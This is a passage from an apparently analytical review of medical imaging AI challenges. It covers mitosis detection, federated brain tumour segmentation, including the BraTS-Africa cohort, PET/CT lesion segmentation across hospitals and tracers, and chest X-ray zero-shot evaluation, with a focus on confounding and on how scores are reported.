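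So the 208% is poor evidence that the algorithms mistook look-alike cells for mitoses more often. In challenging regions, the average algorithm reported about 1.65 mitoses for every real one, compared with 0.85 in hotspots. This still matters to pathologists, because a count that is 65% too high could affect a tumour's grade. Aubreville and colleagues advise against using these algorithms on whole slides without validating them there, which is sensible whatever the cause. They also suggest that the training data lacked variety, but the fall in precision does not establish that. Reporting false detections per square millimetre for each type of region would show much more directly whether the algorithms performed worse on unfamiliar tissue.

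### Why the tumour types are hard to compare

Median F1 ranged from 0.444 for human glioblastoma, a brain cancer, to 0.808 for canine haemangiosarcoma. Aubreville and colleagues describe such differences as blind spots for rare or very irregular tumours. Their list of domains, together with the laboratories named in the 2022 report, shows that readers can learn little from the data about why the scores differ.

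| Scanner | Laboratory | Tumour types |
|---|---|---|
| Hamamatsu S360 | Utrecht | Human melanoma, human colon carcinoma |
| Hamamatsu S360 | Berlin | Canine mast cell tumour |
| Hamamatsu S60 | Erlangen (neuropathology) | Human astrocytoma, human meningioma |
| 3DHISTECH Pannoramic Scan II | Erlangen (pathology) | Human bladder carcinoma |
| 3DHISTECH Pannoramic Scan II | Vienna | Canine breast carcinoma, canine haemangiosarcoma, feline sarcoma, feline lymphoma |
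| 3DHISTECH P1000 | Szeged | Human glioblastoma, human lung adenocarcinoma |

Each tumour type appears in only one row, with one scanner and one laboratory. Tumours within a row can be compared, but a difference between rows could come from the tumour, the scanner, the laboratory or a combination. The 2021 design avoided this by randomly assigning cases of one tumour type to several scanners.

Glioblastoma combines nearly every difficulty. It came from a new laboratory, and its scanner produced images at 0.12 micrometres per pixel, about twice as fine as the rest. It also had only 36 mitoses, while feline lymphoma had 657. An algorithm that found two thirds of the mitoses in each tumour and made two false detections in each of 30 regions per tumour would have an F1 of 0.76 for the lymphoma and 0.40 for the glioblastoma, although it recognised cells equally well in both. In challenging regions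 alone, the lymphoma had the highest median score, 0.634, and the glioblastoma had the lowest, 0.010.

Too few mitoses could thus explain most of the poor result, but there are hints that something else contributed. Xu and colleagues number their tumour types without naming them. If they used the organisers' order, as the pattern of scores suggests, both tumour types from Szeged were among their three worst, with F1 scores of 0.42 and 0.39. The scanner model alone is not an obvious cause, because in 2021 most algorithms performed well on breast cancer scanned with a Panoramic 1000, though at half the resolution. Rescanning some of the Szeged slides on one of the older machines would help separate the scanner's effect from those of the tumours and the laboratory.

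### Whether hotspot scores predict the rest

Across the 14 teams, the correlation between F1 in hotspots and in challenging regions was 0.36, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.201). Aubreville and colleagues correctly conclude that a good algorithm for hotspots is not necessarily good in challenging regions, but the 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.75, so the data are compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a strong positive one. Teams also had similar scores in hotspots, and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation by itself, as with the leading sepsis algorithms. All the other pairs of region types had significant correlations, including random and challenging regions.

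Teams may tune their algorithms on the wrong kind of region. MIDOG's preliminary test set had 20 cases, all hotspots, and the organisers warned teams not to rely on it. Xu and colleagues came 19th there and 7th in the final, and take this as a sign that their method is stable. Their rank improved partly because fewer teams entered the final than the 31 in the preliminary round. Their score relative to the organisers' baseline is more informative, and it rose only from 0.022 below to 0.009 above. The final test also had different tumours, so the new regions may not explain the change.

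### Switching off parts of the submitted algorithms

Organisers usually compare the winners with the rest to learn what makes an algorithm robust. In 2021, five of the seven best teams used ensembling (combining the answers of several models) or test-time augmentation (running a model on rotated or mirrored copies of an image and combining the results). Aubreville and colleagues could not tell whether these techniques had helped, or whether the teams that used them did well because they had also worked harder on everything else.

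In 2025 the organisers tested this directly, using containers that 13 of the 14 ranked detection teams allowed them to reuse. They first ran the containers unchanged and reproduced the official F1 scores to within 0.18 percentage points. They then extracted each program's code and replaced the parts responsible for ensembling and test-time augmentation with versions that switched one technique off. To remove ensembling, they ran each of a team's models alone and averaged the scores. To remove test-time augmentation, they processed each image only in its original orientation.

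The table sets the results beside a simple comparison of the teams' final scores.

| Technique | Detection teams using it | Mean F1 of users minus non-users | Mean gain within the same container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembling | 6 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| Test-time augmentation | 4 | 0.044 | 0.003 |

The organisers measured the effects of ensembling and test-time augmentation by switching off each technique inside the containers. The rest of the algorithm and the test images stayed the same, so any change in score must have come from that technique. Ensembling gave a third of the benefit suggested by the final ranking, and test-time augmentation gave almost none (its median effect was slightly negative). The two techniques look equally valuable in the ranking, but teams that used them also differed from teams that didn't in their networks, training data and probably effort. Leaving out the last-placed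 team, which used neither technique, shrinks the score difference for each to about 0.03, which still overstates the benefit.

A second competition, in which algorithms classified mitoses as normal or atypical, gave similar results. Ensembling raised balanced accuracy (the average recall across the two classes) by 0.013, and test-time augmentation raised it by 0.003.

In the detection task, ensembling gained 0.014 in hotspots, 0.017 in random regions and 0.022 in challenging ones. Aubreville and colleagues infer that ensembling helps more as images become less like the training data. With six teams, this is only suggestive, and the 0.008 difference in gain between hotspots and challenging regions is tiny compared with the 0.256 performance gap between them. The gains may also be slightly overestimated, because a team that set its detection threshold for the whole ensemble may have used a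 threshold that didn't suit its single models.

This method cannot test some explanations. Aubreville and colleagues suspect that teams did better in challenging regions if their training images showed more of the tissue around each mitosis, since two of the extra datasets contained only small patches centred on single cells. This again compares teams that differ in many ways. Nobody can switch off training data in a finished container, because the data's influence is spread through the network's weights. Testing the idea would require training the same algorithm twice, once with the wider images and once with the small patches.

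## Brain tumour segmentation at 32 institutions and in African patients

The mitosis organisers could choose scanners and tissue regions because they had the slides. Privacy law often stops hospitals from sharing brain scans, so organisers who want to test algorithms at many unseen hospitals may have to send the algorithms there. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes the first challenge to do so, the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge. In 2022 its organisers tested 41 algorithms on scans from 2,625 patients at 32 institutions on six continents.

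The algorithms had to outline gliomas, a group of brain tumours that includes the aggressive glioblastoma, using four types of MRI scan taken before surgery. The training data covered 1,251 patients from 23 institutions and came from the Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) challenge, which has run since 2012. Five of the 41 algorithms were new entries. The organisers converted the other 36 from BraTS 2021, where teams had trained on the same images.

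FeTS also ran a contest on federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of patient data. In a simulation, seven teams looked for better ways to combine the updates. Several found that training at only some of the hospitals in each round saved time without lowering accuracy.

### Sending the algorithm to the hospital

Zenk (2025), in *Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Algorithms in the Context of Federated Data*, sets out how the evaluation worked:

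1. Teams submitted containers. The organisers converted them to a second format, because some hospitals did not allow the first, and tried each one on a few training cases. An algorithm could use at most 11 GB of graphics memory and 180 seconds per patient.
2. Experts at each hospital outlined the tumours in their own patients, following the BraTS protocol. Most hospitals had done this for an earlier project, with software that drew a first draft for the experts to correct.
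3. A program at the hospital ran every algorithm and compared its outlines with the local reference.
4. The hospital sent back the scores for each patient. Most hospitals also sent summary information about their patients and scanners.

The organisers coordinated this with MedPerf, an open tool described in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*. Fixing technical faults by email and video call took much longer than running the algorithms, since all 41 together needed 86 hours for 100 patients on one graphics card. The whole process lasted from a few weeks to half a year. Some of the older containers would not run on certain hospitals' graphics cards, so five institutions have incomplete results, and the organisers left four out of the ranking. The five new entries ran everywhere because the organisers had recommended a compatible software base to those teams.

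The first drafts in step 2 are a more serious problem. They came from three networks trained, like the competing algorithms, on BraTS data. If an expert accepted most of a draft, the reference would resemble what the competing algorithms tend to draw, and their scores at that hospital would be too high. One of the three networks used nnU-Net, a self-configuring segmentation program, and 9 of the 20 best entries were also at least partly based on it. Organisers could measure this bias by asking experts to outline a sample of tumours from scratch.

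### Checking images the organisers cannot see

Before the evaluation, each hospital ran a reference algorithm on a few standard cases and then on its own patients' scans. If the algorithm failed on the standard cases, the software was at fault. If it did badly only on the local scans, the hospital might have damaged images or wrongly coded labels. A genuine performance drop would look the same, so someone at the hospital has to inspect the scans to find the cause.

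After the challenge, 16 institutions could share the scans of 1,201 test patients. Zenk inspected all of them and found major errors in 125 (10.4%). Some outlines were empty or extremely noisy, one hospital submitted 11 duplicate scans, and in other cases the software failed to align the images or remove the skull properly. The organisers excluded these 125 patients. Nobody inspected the other 1,549 test patients in this way. If their error rate were the same, about 160 of them would have major errors.

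Excluding the faulty cases hardly changed the results, possibly because the algorithms had learnt the same mistakes. In 43 patients, annotators had marked blood as enhancing tumour, the part that brightens after an injection of contrast agent. Blood is also bright on the scan taken after the injection, but it was already bright beforehand. The training labels contain this error too, so an algorithm that repeats it can score well.

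A hospital that cannot share images could use an existing algorithm to look for errors. Zenk and colleagues sorted the inspected patients by the Dice score of the BraTS 2021 winner, and the lowest fifth contained 54.4% of the cases with major errors. This fifth had about 68 errors in 240 patients (28%), compared with 57 in the other 961 (6%). Checking only these cases would save a lot of work, but it would remove errors that lower scores and leave those that raise them, so the hospital should also inspect a random sample.

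### Strong averages and weak sites

The challenge scored three overlapping regions. For comparison, the table gives typical Dice scores between human annotators, which Zenk cites from earlier BraTS data, and the scores of strong algorithms on BraTS 2021. The BraTS 2021 scores come from the systematic review *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* (Almudaimeegh, Alwashmi and Hamd, 2026).

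| Region | What it includes | Between annotators | Strong algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | Tumour core and surrounding swelling | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Tumour core | Enhancing tumour and dead tissue | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Enhancing tumour | Tissue that brightens after contrast | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The two columns come from different patients, so they don't show that algorithms outline tumours better than people do.

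In FeTS, the best algorithms had a mean Dice score of around 0.9 over the three tumour regions at most institutions. Scores were clearly lower at four sites, usually because of lower scores for the tumour core and the enhancing tumour. The leading algorithms scored about the same within any one institution, and the differences between institutions were much larger. A hospital would therefore have gained little by switching from one top-ranked algorithm to another.

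Six of the institutions had also supplied training data from other patients, so their 385 test patients serve as a reference set. The algorithms did not consistently do better on these patients than on those from the 26 unseen institutions, and individual failures occurred in both groups. Zenk and colleagues conclude that a large and varied training set can be enough for good typical performance at new hospitals.

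That is plausible, but the comparison may hide a drop. All six seen institutions were among the eight whose test data came from BraTS, where two experienced neuroradiologists approved the outlines. The organisers had asked the other 24 institutions to correct drafts from BraTS-trained networks. If those drafts raised the scores at unseen hospitals, they could have offset a real loss. The organisers also trained no algorithms on the unseen hospitals' patients, so nobody can tell how much of the weak sites' low scores came from harder cases and how much from poor transfer.

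#### How a failing site disappears

Patient numbers varied widely. North America supplied 1,053 test patients from 14 institutions and Europe 954 from nine, but Africa supplied only 17, all from one institution. Suppose an algorithm scores 0.90 everywhere except at the African site, where it scores 0.50 (these scores are invented). The average over all patients is

(2,608 × 0.90 + 17 × 0.50) / 2,625 = 0.897

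An algorithm that is nearly useless at one hospital therefore loses only 0.003 from its average score. Weighting each institution equally lowers the average to 0.888, which still looks fine.

The FeTS organisers gave every institution equal weight, whatever its size, by ranking the algorithms separately at each one and averaging the ranks. But ranks only compare algorithms with one another. If every algorithm's score fell from 0.90 to 0.60 at one institution, the ranking would not change. Organisers therefore also need to publish the scores at each institution.

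A site's median score can also hide failures. For the 20 best algorithms, Zenk plots the median and 10th percentile at each institution. The median was mostly above 0.9, but at several institutions the 10th percentile was far lower. A high median with a low 10th percentile suggests that the algorithm fails on particular patients, whereas a low median suggests a problem that affects most patients, such as an unfamiliar scanner.

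#### Bad luck at small sites

Reporting the worst site can also mislead, because some site will score lowest even if an algorithm works equally well at all of them. If 32 hospitals each had 17 patients, a true mean Dice score of 0.88 and a standard deviation between patients of 0.12, the worst hospital would typically score about 0.82 by chance alone. Many algorithms doing badly at the same site doesn't rule out chance, since they all process the same patients.

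A mixed model with a random effect for site deals with this by pulling each site's score towards the overall mean:

adjusted score = overall mean + w × (site mean − overall mean)

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of patients at the site, σ is the standard deviation between patients within a site, and τ is the standard deviation of the true site means. With σ = 0.12 and τ = 0.03, σ²/τ² is 16. Suppose two sites both score 0.80 when the overall mean is 0.88. If one has 17 patients, its w is 0.52 and its adjusted score is 0.84. If the other has 200, its w is 0.93 and its adjusted score is 0.81, so its low score is stronger evidence of a real drop in performance.

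This adjustment is useful for deciding where to investigate first. It shouldn't replace the raw score, because it can make a small hospital with a real problem look almost normal.

### What went wrong

Zenk looked through shared scans on which the best algorithms had done badly. For the whole tumour, the algorithms sometimes marked bright areas caused by another disease as swelling. They labelled parts of the tumour core as dead tissue despite little sign of it in the images, although annotators also disagree about this. They missed small spots of enhancing tumour away from the main mass and marked tissue as enhancing when it had already been bright before the contrast injection.

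These mistakes explain poor results in individual patients, but explaining the weak sites would require comparing how often each problem occurred at weak and strong sites, as with smoke in the surgical video.

Small or absent regions are another cause. In 117 of the 2,625 patients (4.5%), the reference contained no enhancing tumour, which can happen with less aggressive gliomas. For these patients, the BraTS rules give an algorithm a score of 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks even a single point. Suppose an algorithm scores 0.85 in patients who have enhancing tumour and correctly marks nothing in half of those who don't. Case mix alone would then lower its average from 0.83 at a hospital where 5% of patients have no enhancing tumour to 0.78 at one where 20% have none.

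The organisers could study tumour size because they had it for each patient. They had age, sex, genetic status and scanner details only as summaries for whole institutions, and some institutions sent none. The 19 that described their scanners listed 21 models from four manufacturers. If a hospital used two scanners, nobody outside it could tell which one the failed cases came from. Zenk recommends collecting these details for each patient in future. The local program could read the scanner model and field strength from the image file and return them with the Dice score, if the hospital agreed.

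### The BraTS-Africa challenge

Results from seventeen patients at one site are very little evidence about Africa, which challenges rarely include, as Reinke and colleagues found. Adewole, Rudie and colleagues (2023), in *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2023*, introduced BraTS-Africa, a competition on gliomas in patients from sub-Saharan Africa. According to *EMedNeXt* (2025), which describes an entry for the 2025 edition, the data came from clinical sites in Nigeria and included 60 training patients and 35 validation patients. Some of the scanners were low-field machines, whose weaker magnets tend to give noisier images. *How We Won BraTS-SSA 2025* (2025), by the winners of that edition, adds that scanner quality, clinical settings and imaging protocols all varied.

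There is little evidence on how much accuracy algorithms lose in African patients. Zenk shows a network trained mostly on adults from North America and Europe making obvious errors on a scan from an African clinic, but chose that scan to illustrate failure. *Training Beyond Convergence* (2026) still describes it as uncertain whether algorithms trained on BraTS data work in sub-Saharan clinics. Almudaimeegh and colleagues report drops of 2.5 to 15 percentage points when brain tumour algorithms were tested on outside data, but that range isn't specific to Africa. A single reviewer also selected and assessed the studies, rating 59 of 117 at high risk of bias for external validation.

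A leaderboard of algorithms already trained on African cases cannot settle the question, because these patients are no longer an unseen cohort. It also can't show how much the African cases helped. EMedNeXt was trained on other glioma patients as well because 60 African cases were too few, and *Brain Tumor Segmentation in Sub-Sahara Africa with Advanced Transformer and ConvNet Methods* (2025) also used data mixing, along with fine-tuning (further training of an existing network). These are sensible ways to build a good algorithm, but a high score could come from the African cases, the other patients or the network.

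Organisers could find out with Koh and colleagues' "mixed-to-test" comparison. They would train the same algorithm twice, once on 1,251 patients from elsewhere and once with 60 of those patients replaced by African patients, then test both versions on the same held-out African patients. Adding a reference test set from the original training hospitals would also let them measure the performance drop.

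The number of test patients would limit how small a gain the test could detect. If the gain varied between patients with a standard deviation of 0.10, a test on 35 patients would give a 95% interval of about 0.03 either side of the mean gain. It could detect a mean gain of 0.05 but not reliably one of 0.02.

### Patients, scanners or late diagnosis?

Comparing the Nigerian cohort with the rest confounds several possible causes of the drop. The Nigerian patients live in a different place from most of the training patients, their hospitals have different scanners and ways of working, and they may reach hospital later, when their tumours are larger. Even an accurate measurement of the drop would therefore not show that it was caused by differences in how African patients' tumours look.

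| Possible cause | Comparison that would help isolate it |
|---|---|
| Field strength | Scan the same patients on a low-field and a standard machine |
| Image quality | Add noise and blur to good scans, then score them again |
| Later presentation | Compare patients from both cohorts with tumours of similar size |
| Patient population | Compare Nigerian patients with others scanned on similar machines at a similar stage |

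The second comparison is the easiest because it needs no new patients, but added noise only imitates a low-field scan, because field strength also affects the contrast between tissues. Preprocessing can also hide the difference in resolution. The BraTS software resamples every scan to points one millimetre apart, so a coarse scan has the same dimensions as a sharp one but lacks its detail.

If African patients have larger tumours because they present later, the performance drop could look smaller. Dice scores are usually higher for large regions, because a small error at the edge matters less, and this could offset some of the effect of poorer images on the score.

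The reference labels differ too. In *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge*, Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) explain that doctors diagnosed the African gliomas from images, whereas tissue examination confirmed the other gliomas in their dataset. Some of the African tumours may therefore be another type. Local radiologists and trainees corrected the African outlines before a BraTS neuroradiologist approved them. A blinded panel, like the one suggested for the dementia cohorts, could check whether labelling contributes to a performance drop.

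Tang and colleagues describe the plans for FeTS++ 2027, which will include the African cohort among more than 3,500 patients. The organisers will evaluate algorithms in a simulator instead of sending them to hospitals. A new task is to distinguish gliomas from meningiomas, tumours of the brain's lining. Of the 26 training sites, 16 have only gliomas and two have only meningiomas, so an algorithm could often predict the tumour type by identifying the hospital, as with the Chagas recordings. The organisers acknowledge this and will use metrics that allow for unequal numbers of the two tumours, but those metrics don't remove the shortcut if the same hospitals supply the test patients. A better test would measure how well algorithms distinguish the two tumours within the sites that have both.

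## PET/CT lesion segmentation with a new hospital and a new tracer

The Nigerian brain scans differed from the training data in several ways at once. To separate the effects of two differences, organisers can test every combination of them. The autoPET challenges gradually adopted this design, with hospital and tracer as the two factors.

A PET/CT scan starts with an injection of a weakly radioactive tracer. The PET scanner maps where the tracer collects, and a CT scan from the same session shows the anatomy. FDG, which The Cancer Imaging Archive describes as the most widely used tracer in cancer care, marks tissue that takes up a lot of sugar, as many tumours do. PSMA tracers attach to a protein that most prostate cancers carry in large amounts. Healthy organs take up tracers too. The brain and heart are bright with FDG, the liver, spleen and salivary glands are bright with PSMA, and the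 kidneys are bright with both. An algorithm that outlines tumours has to learn which bright areas are normal, and what it learns from one tracer can be wrong for the other.

### One training source, five test groups

*AutoPET Challenge on Fully Automated Lesion Segmentation in Oncologic PET/CT Imaging* (Dexl, Gatidis and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of autoPET II, the 2023 edition. In the first edition, algorithms trained on FDG scans from University Hospital Tübingen did worse on scans from elsewhere. AutoPET II used the same training data, 1,014 FDG scans of 900 patients from a single scanner, but tested algorithms on a wider range of scans. Seventeen teams submitted containers, which the organisers ran on 200 hidden scans.

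| Test group | Hospital | Tracer | Patients | Scans | Scans with tumour | Mean tumour volume in those scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Tübingen | FDG | 50 with lymphoma, lung cancer, melanoma or no tumour | 50 | 31 | 230 mL |
| Other cancers | Tübingen | FDG | 25 with one of nine other cancers | 25 | 25 | 48 mL |
| New hospital | Munich | FDG | 25 with lymphoma or lung cancer | 25 | 25 | 154 mL |
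| Children | Essen | FDG | 50, average age 10 | 50 | 37 | 140 mL |
| New tracer | Munich | PSMA | 48 men with suspected or confirmed prostate cancer | 50 | 25 | 293 mL |

The next table gives the best Dice score in each group and the average volume per scan that the median team wrongly marked or missed. A marked region counted as a false positive if it touched no lesion, and a lesion counted as missed if no marked region touched it.

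| Test group | Best Dice | False positives | Missed lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.851 | Below 22 mL | Below 37 mL |
| Other cancers | 0.533 | Below 22 mL | Below 37 mL |
| New hospital | 0.758 | Below 22 mL | Below 37 mL |
| Children | 0.45 | 22 mL | 37 mL |
| New tracer | 0.278 | 630 mL | Below 37 mL |

The median team's Dice score was 0.736 on the reference group, 0.324 on the children and 0.184 on the PSMA scans, drops of about 0.41 and 0.55.

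The ranking by false-positive volume, one of three, also depended almost entirely on the PSMA scans. Over the whole test set, the median submission wrongly marked 165 mL per scan as lesion. PSMA scans made up a quarter of the set, and at 630 mL each they account for roughly 158 of those 165 mL.

Patients in the "other cancers" group were scanned at the same hospital on the same scanner, but they had far less tumour as well as an unfamiliar disease. Some of the drop could therefore come from smaller tumours, which would be hard to score well on in any cancer. If an algorithm outlined every lesion perfectly but also marked 20 mL of normal tissue, its Dice score would be 0.96 in a patient with 230 mL of tumour and 0.83 in a patient with 48 mL.

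The children's scans differed in hospital, scanner and patient age all at once. They also contained more lesions with low tracer uptake, which algorithms missed more often in every group. The median team missed between a quarter and just over a third of the children's total tumour volume, depending on whether the published average includes scans without tumours.

Dexl and colleagues also picked the submission with the highest Dice score for each scan. This method can't be used in a clinic because it requires knowing the correct segmentation, but it shows how much the teams' failures overlapped. It raised the best score from 0.533 to 0.673 on the other cancers, but only from 0.278 to 0.324 on PSMA. Almost every algorithm therefore failed on the same PSMA scans, as one would expect if their shared training data were the cause. On 20 of the 200 scans, which had small single lesions, faint lesions,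 or tumours in unusual places such as the bladder, no submission scored above 0.10.

### Why the algorithms still found prostate cancer

Dexl and colleagues were surprised that the algorithms detected most of the lesions on PSMA scans. One explanation is that tumours tend to be bright with either tracer. An algorithm that marks any bright spot where FDG scans are normally dark will detect many prostate cancers without having been trained on any. It will also mark the salivary and tear glands, liver, spleen and gallbladder, as most of the submissions did, which can produce a large false-positive volume.

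The winning team, BAMF Health, trained its network with organ outlines, and it marked less normal abdominal tissue as lesion than most teams' networks did. But a scaled-up version of the ordinary nnU-Net had the lowest false-positive volume of all, so the organ outlines may not explain BAMF Health's result.

The many bright lesions in the PSMA group also helped keep its average sensitivity up, even though detection of faint lesions fell much as it did in the children. Comparing groups within the same band of brightness is therefore fairer than comparing their overall sensitivity.

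The scoring was also very lenient. A lesion counted as detected if the algorithm marked a single voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of it. If a 5 mL lesion lay against the bladder, and an algorithm marked all 200 mL of the bladder plus one voxel of the lesion, its sensitivity would be 100% and its missed volume would be zero. Its false-positive volume would also be zero, because the marked region overlaps a lesion. Only the Dice score, which would be close to 0, would show the failure.

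The high sensitivity therefore shows that the algorithms marked at least part of most lesions, but not how well they outlined them. Dexl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They add that the volume of correctly detected tumour also stayed high, which is reassuring if they measured the actual overlap, but less so if they counted the whole volume of every lesion touched. Organisers could settle this by reporting sensitivity at several minimum overlaps, such as one voxel, 10% and 50%.

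Even good detection may not be enough for clinical use. *Artificial intelligence for TNM staging in NSCLC* applied the algorithm that later won autoPET III to FDG scans of lung cancer patients from outside the challenge. According to ReachMD's *Evaluating AI-Driven Segmentation for TNM Staging in NSCLC* (2025), the algorithm found 95.8% of lesions in 306 patients, with a mean Dice score of 0.64. When the researchers staged the cancers from its outlines, they got the overall stage right for only 67.7% of patients.

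### Crossing hospital with tracer

Suppose an algorithm trained on FDG scans from hospital A has these Dice scores (all invented):

| | FDG | PSMA | Change with PSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Hospital B | 0.74 | 0.34 | −0.40 |
| Change at hospital B | −0.06 | −0.16 | |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the levels of the other factor. For the hospital it is (−0.06 − 0.16) / 2 = −0.11, and for the tracer it is (−0.30 − 0.40) / 2 = −0.35.

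If the effects of the two changes were additive, the PSMA score at hospital B would be 0.80 − 0.06 − 0.30 = 0.44. The actual score is 0.34, and the further loss of 0.10 is the interaction. It could arise if, for example, hospital B's scanners produced noisy PSMA images but good FDG ones.

An analyst with only the first and last cells, FDG at A and PSMA at B, would see a drop of 0.46 but couldn't tell how much came from the hospital and how much from the tracer. The mitosis challenge had the same problem with tumour types that each came from one scanner. Adding FDG scans from B splits the drop into 0.06 for the hospital and 0.40 for the tracer. But the 0.40 includes the interaction between hospital and tracer, and separating that from the tracer's own effect requires PSMA scans from A.

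autoPET II filled three of the four cells. It had FDG scans from Tübingen and Munich and PSMA scans from Munich, but none from Tübingen. The best Dice score was 0.09 lower on Munich's FDG scans than on the Tübingen reference group, and a further 0.48 lower on Munich's PSMA scans. The second figure is more trustworthy as a comparison, because the same team, Isensee, was best in both Munich groups and the scans came from the same four machines. Whether PSMA would have cost as much in Tübingen is unknown.

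The patients still differed. Those who had FDG scans in Munich had lymphoma or lung cancer and averaged 56 years old, while the men who had PSMA scans averaged 71. The 0.48 therefore combines the effects of a new tracer and a new disease. Dexl and colleagues interpret their results as the joint effect of scanner, population, tracer and annotation.

Scanning the same people with both tracers would remove the differences between patients. Another challenge, DeepPSMA, has such pairs for 100 patients at the Peter MacCallum Cancer Centre in Australia, according to *Three-Phase Scribble-Adaptive Curriculum Learning for autoPETV Grand Challenge* (2026). The paper describes an entry to the latest autoPET that used the pairs for training but not validation, partly because DeepPSMA's labels follow an uptake threshold, whereas autoPET's experts drew outlines by hand. A crossed test would need the same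 labelling method for every scan.

### autoPET III completes the table

*Automated Lesion Segmentation in Whole-Body PET/CT*, the design document for autoPET III (2024), assigns 50 test scans to each combination of hospital and tracer so that the organisers can "cross-evaluate the effects of center and tracer".

| | FDG | PSMA |
|---|---|---|
| Tübingen | 50 test scans, 1,014 training scans | 50 test scans, no training scans |
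| Munich | 50 test scans, no training scans | 50 test scans, 597 training scans |

This completes the table, but for a different experiment. The algorithms had trained on scans from both hospitals and with both tracers, and only two hospital-tracer pairings were absent from their training data. Their scores on PSMA scans from Tübingen cannot replace the missing autoPET II scores, because that challenge's official training data contained no PSMA scans.

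The new layout has a useful property. Each hospital and each tracer appears once among the seen pairings and once among the unseen ones, so any general difference between hospitals or between tracers cancels out of

loss on unseen pairings = (FDG Tübingen + PSMA Munich) / 2 − (FDG Munich + PSMA Tübingen) / 2

Difficulty specific to one pairing of hospital and tracer does not cancel. If Tübingen's PSMA patients happened to have unusually faint lesions, for example, that pairing would be harder for any algorithm, whatever its training. To check for this, researchers could train a second version of an algorithm on FDG scans from Munich and PSMA scans from Tübingen. Any loss due to unfamiliar pairings would then move to FDG scans from Tübingen and PSMA scans from Munich, while any difference in difficulty would stay where it was.

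Dexl, Jeblick and colleagues (2026), in *The AutoPET3 Challenge*, report that the winner had a mean Dice score of 0.66 over the four pairings of hospital and tracer, with 3.18 mL of missed lesions and 2.78 mL of false positives. They conclude that performance on the seen pairings is sufficient and probably close to the agreement between human readers, but that unseen pairings remain an open problem, mainly because the algorithms overestimate tumour volume. Among the leading teams, differences between patients affected the scores much more than the choice of algorithm did. The review *Applications of artificial intelligence in nuclear medicine* is less positive, describing the Dice scores of one of the best entries as low and widely varying between applications and centres.

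The labels might explain part of the overestimation. One radiologist outlined the FDG lesions from Tübingen and another outlined those from Munich. If the Munich radiologist drew tighter outlines, an algorithm trained on the Tübingen outlines would seem to overestimate on the Munich scans. The design document gives a 5% to 30% difference in volume between outlines. An outline that contains the whole reference and is 30% larger has a Dice score of 2 / 2.3 = 0.87, so a difference in drawing style alone could lower the score by 0.13. This explanation doesn't apply to PSMA, because a single reader outlined those lesions at both hospitals and a radiologist reviewed them. Publishing the volume error separately for each unseen pairing of hospital and tracer would help show how much the labels matter.

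The organisers had planned to rank the teams with a mixed model that treated hospital and tracer as random effects. After the contest, jdex (2024) announced in the forum post *Final submission* that the method "did not perform as expected" and that the organisers had switched to another, but did not say what went wrong. Random effects are an awkward choice here because they describe how much hospitals or tracers vary in general, and two of each are too few to estimate that. Fixed effects for hospital, tracer and their interaction, with random effects for patient and algorithm, would make more sense for explaining a drop between the four combinations of hospital and tracer.

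### Training on the new tracer

A hospital that adopts PSMA scans could train its algorithm on them, so testing an algorithm trained without them looks artificial. Results from autoPET II and autoPET III suggest that training on PSMA scans works well. The winner's false-positive volume was 87.8 mL per scan in autoPET II and 2.78 mL in autoPET III, even though the share of PSMA scans in the test set had risen from a quarter to half. The test scans and the algorithms also differed between the challenges, but a 97% fall is hard to explain without the 597 PSMA scans added to the training set.

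*MUST-PET (2026)* offers a more direct comparison, though on a different task, reconstructing scans. It compares a network pretrained on FDG alone with one pretrained on several tracers. On two sets of PSMA scans that neither had trained on, the multi-tracer network's reconstruction error was 2% and 4% lower. The FDG-only network did better on FDG scans, but some of those may have been in its training data, which would make its FDG score too good and exaggerate its drop on PSMA.

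Dexl and colleagues accept that hospitals would generally prefer an algorithm trained on the tracer they use, and call testing across tracers exploratory. They give two reasons for doing it anyway. First, it exposes failures that stay hidden when training and test data match, such as marking healthy glands as lesions. Second, the algorithms still find most lesions, so they could draft annotations for a new training set, and experts could then remove the false positives. The hospital could retrain the algorithm on this set and repeat the process.

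The first reason is convincing. The second depends on the quality of the drafts, which single-voxel detection doesn't measure. If a draft covers very little of a lesion, an expert must redraw it. And if experts only delete false positives, the missed lesions, many of them faint, would stay unlabelled in the new training data, and the next algorithm would learn to ignore them. An organiser could test the idea by having experts annotate some PSMA scans from drafts and others from scratch, then comparing the time taken and the lesions missed. The autoPET organisers have since moved towards this kind of collaboration in later editions, where a person guides the algorithm while it outlines the tumours.

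## External scores that mislead in X-ray, ultrasound and eye imaging

The autoPET organisers could choose how many scans to test from each hospital and with each tracer. But many other organisers have to use whatever outside images they can get, and these may differ from the internal test set in difficulty, in disease prevalence and in how experts labelled them. Scores can then rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with how well an algorithm transfers.

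### Higher scores on another hospital's X-rays

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on chest X-rays. In one of its two tasks, algorithms had to recognise six findings, including scoliosis (a curved spine) and goitre (an enlarged thyroid), without having trained on labelled examples of them. Teams trained on 142,928 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with labels for 30 other findings. The organisers then tested the algorithms on a reference set of 305 more PadChest images and on 79 images from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), an American research hospital.

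They ranked the teams by mean average precision. For each finding, the algorithm ranks the images from most to least suspicious. Precision is calculated at each image that truly shows the finding, counting that image and all those ranked above it, and the average of these values is the average precision for that finding. The final score is the mean over all findings.

| Team | Mean average precision, PadChest | Mean average precision, NIH | AUC, PadChest | AUC, NIH |
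|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.436 | 0.514 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| B | 0.272 | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.629 |
| G | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.525 |

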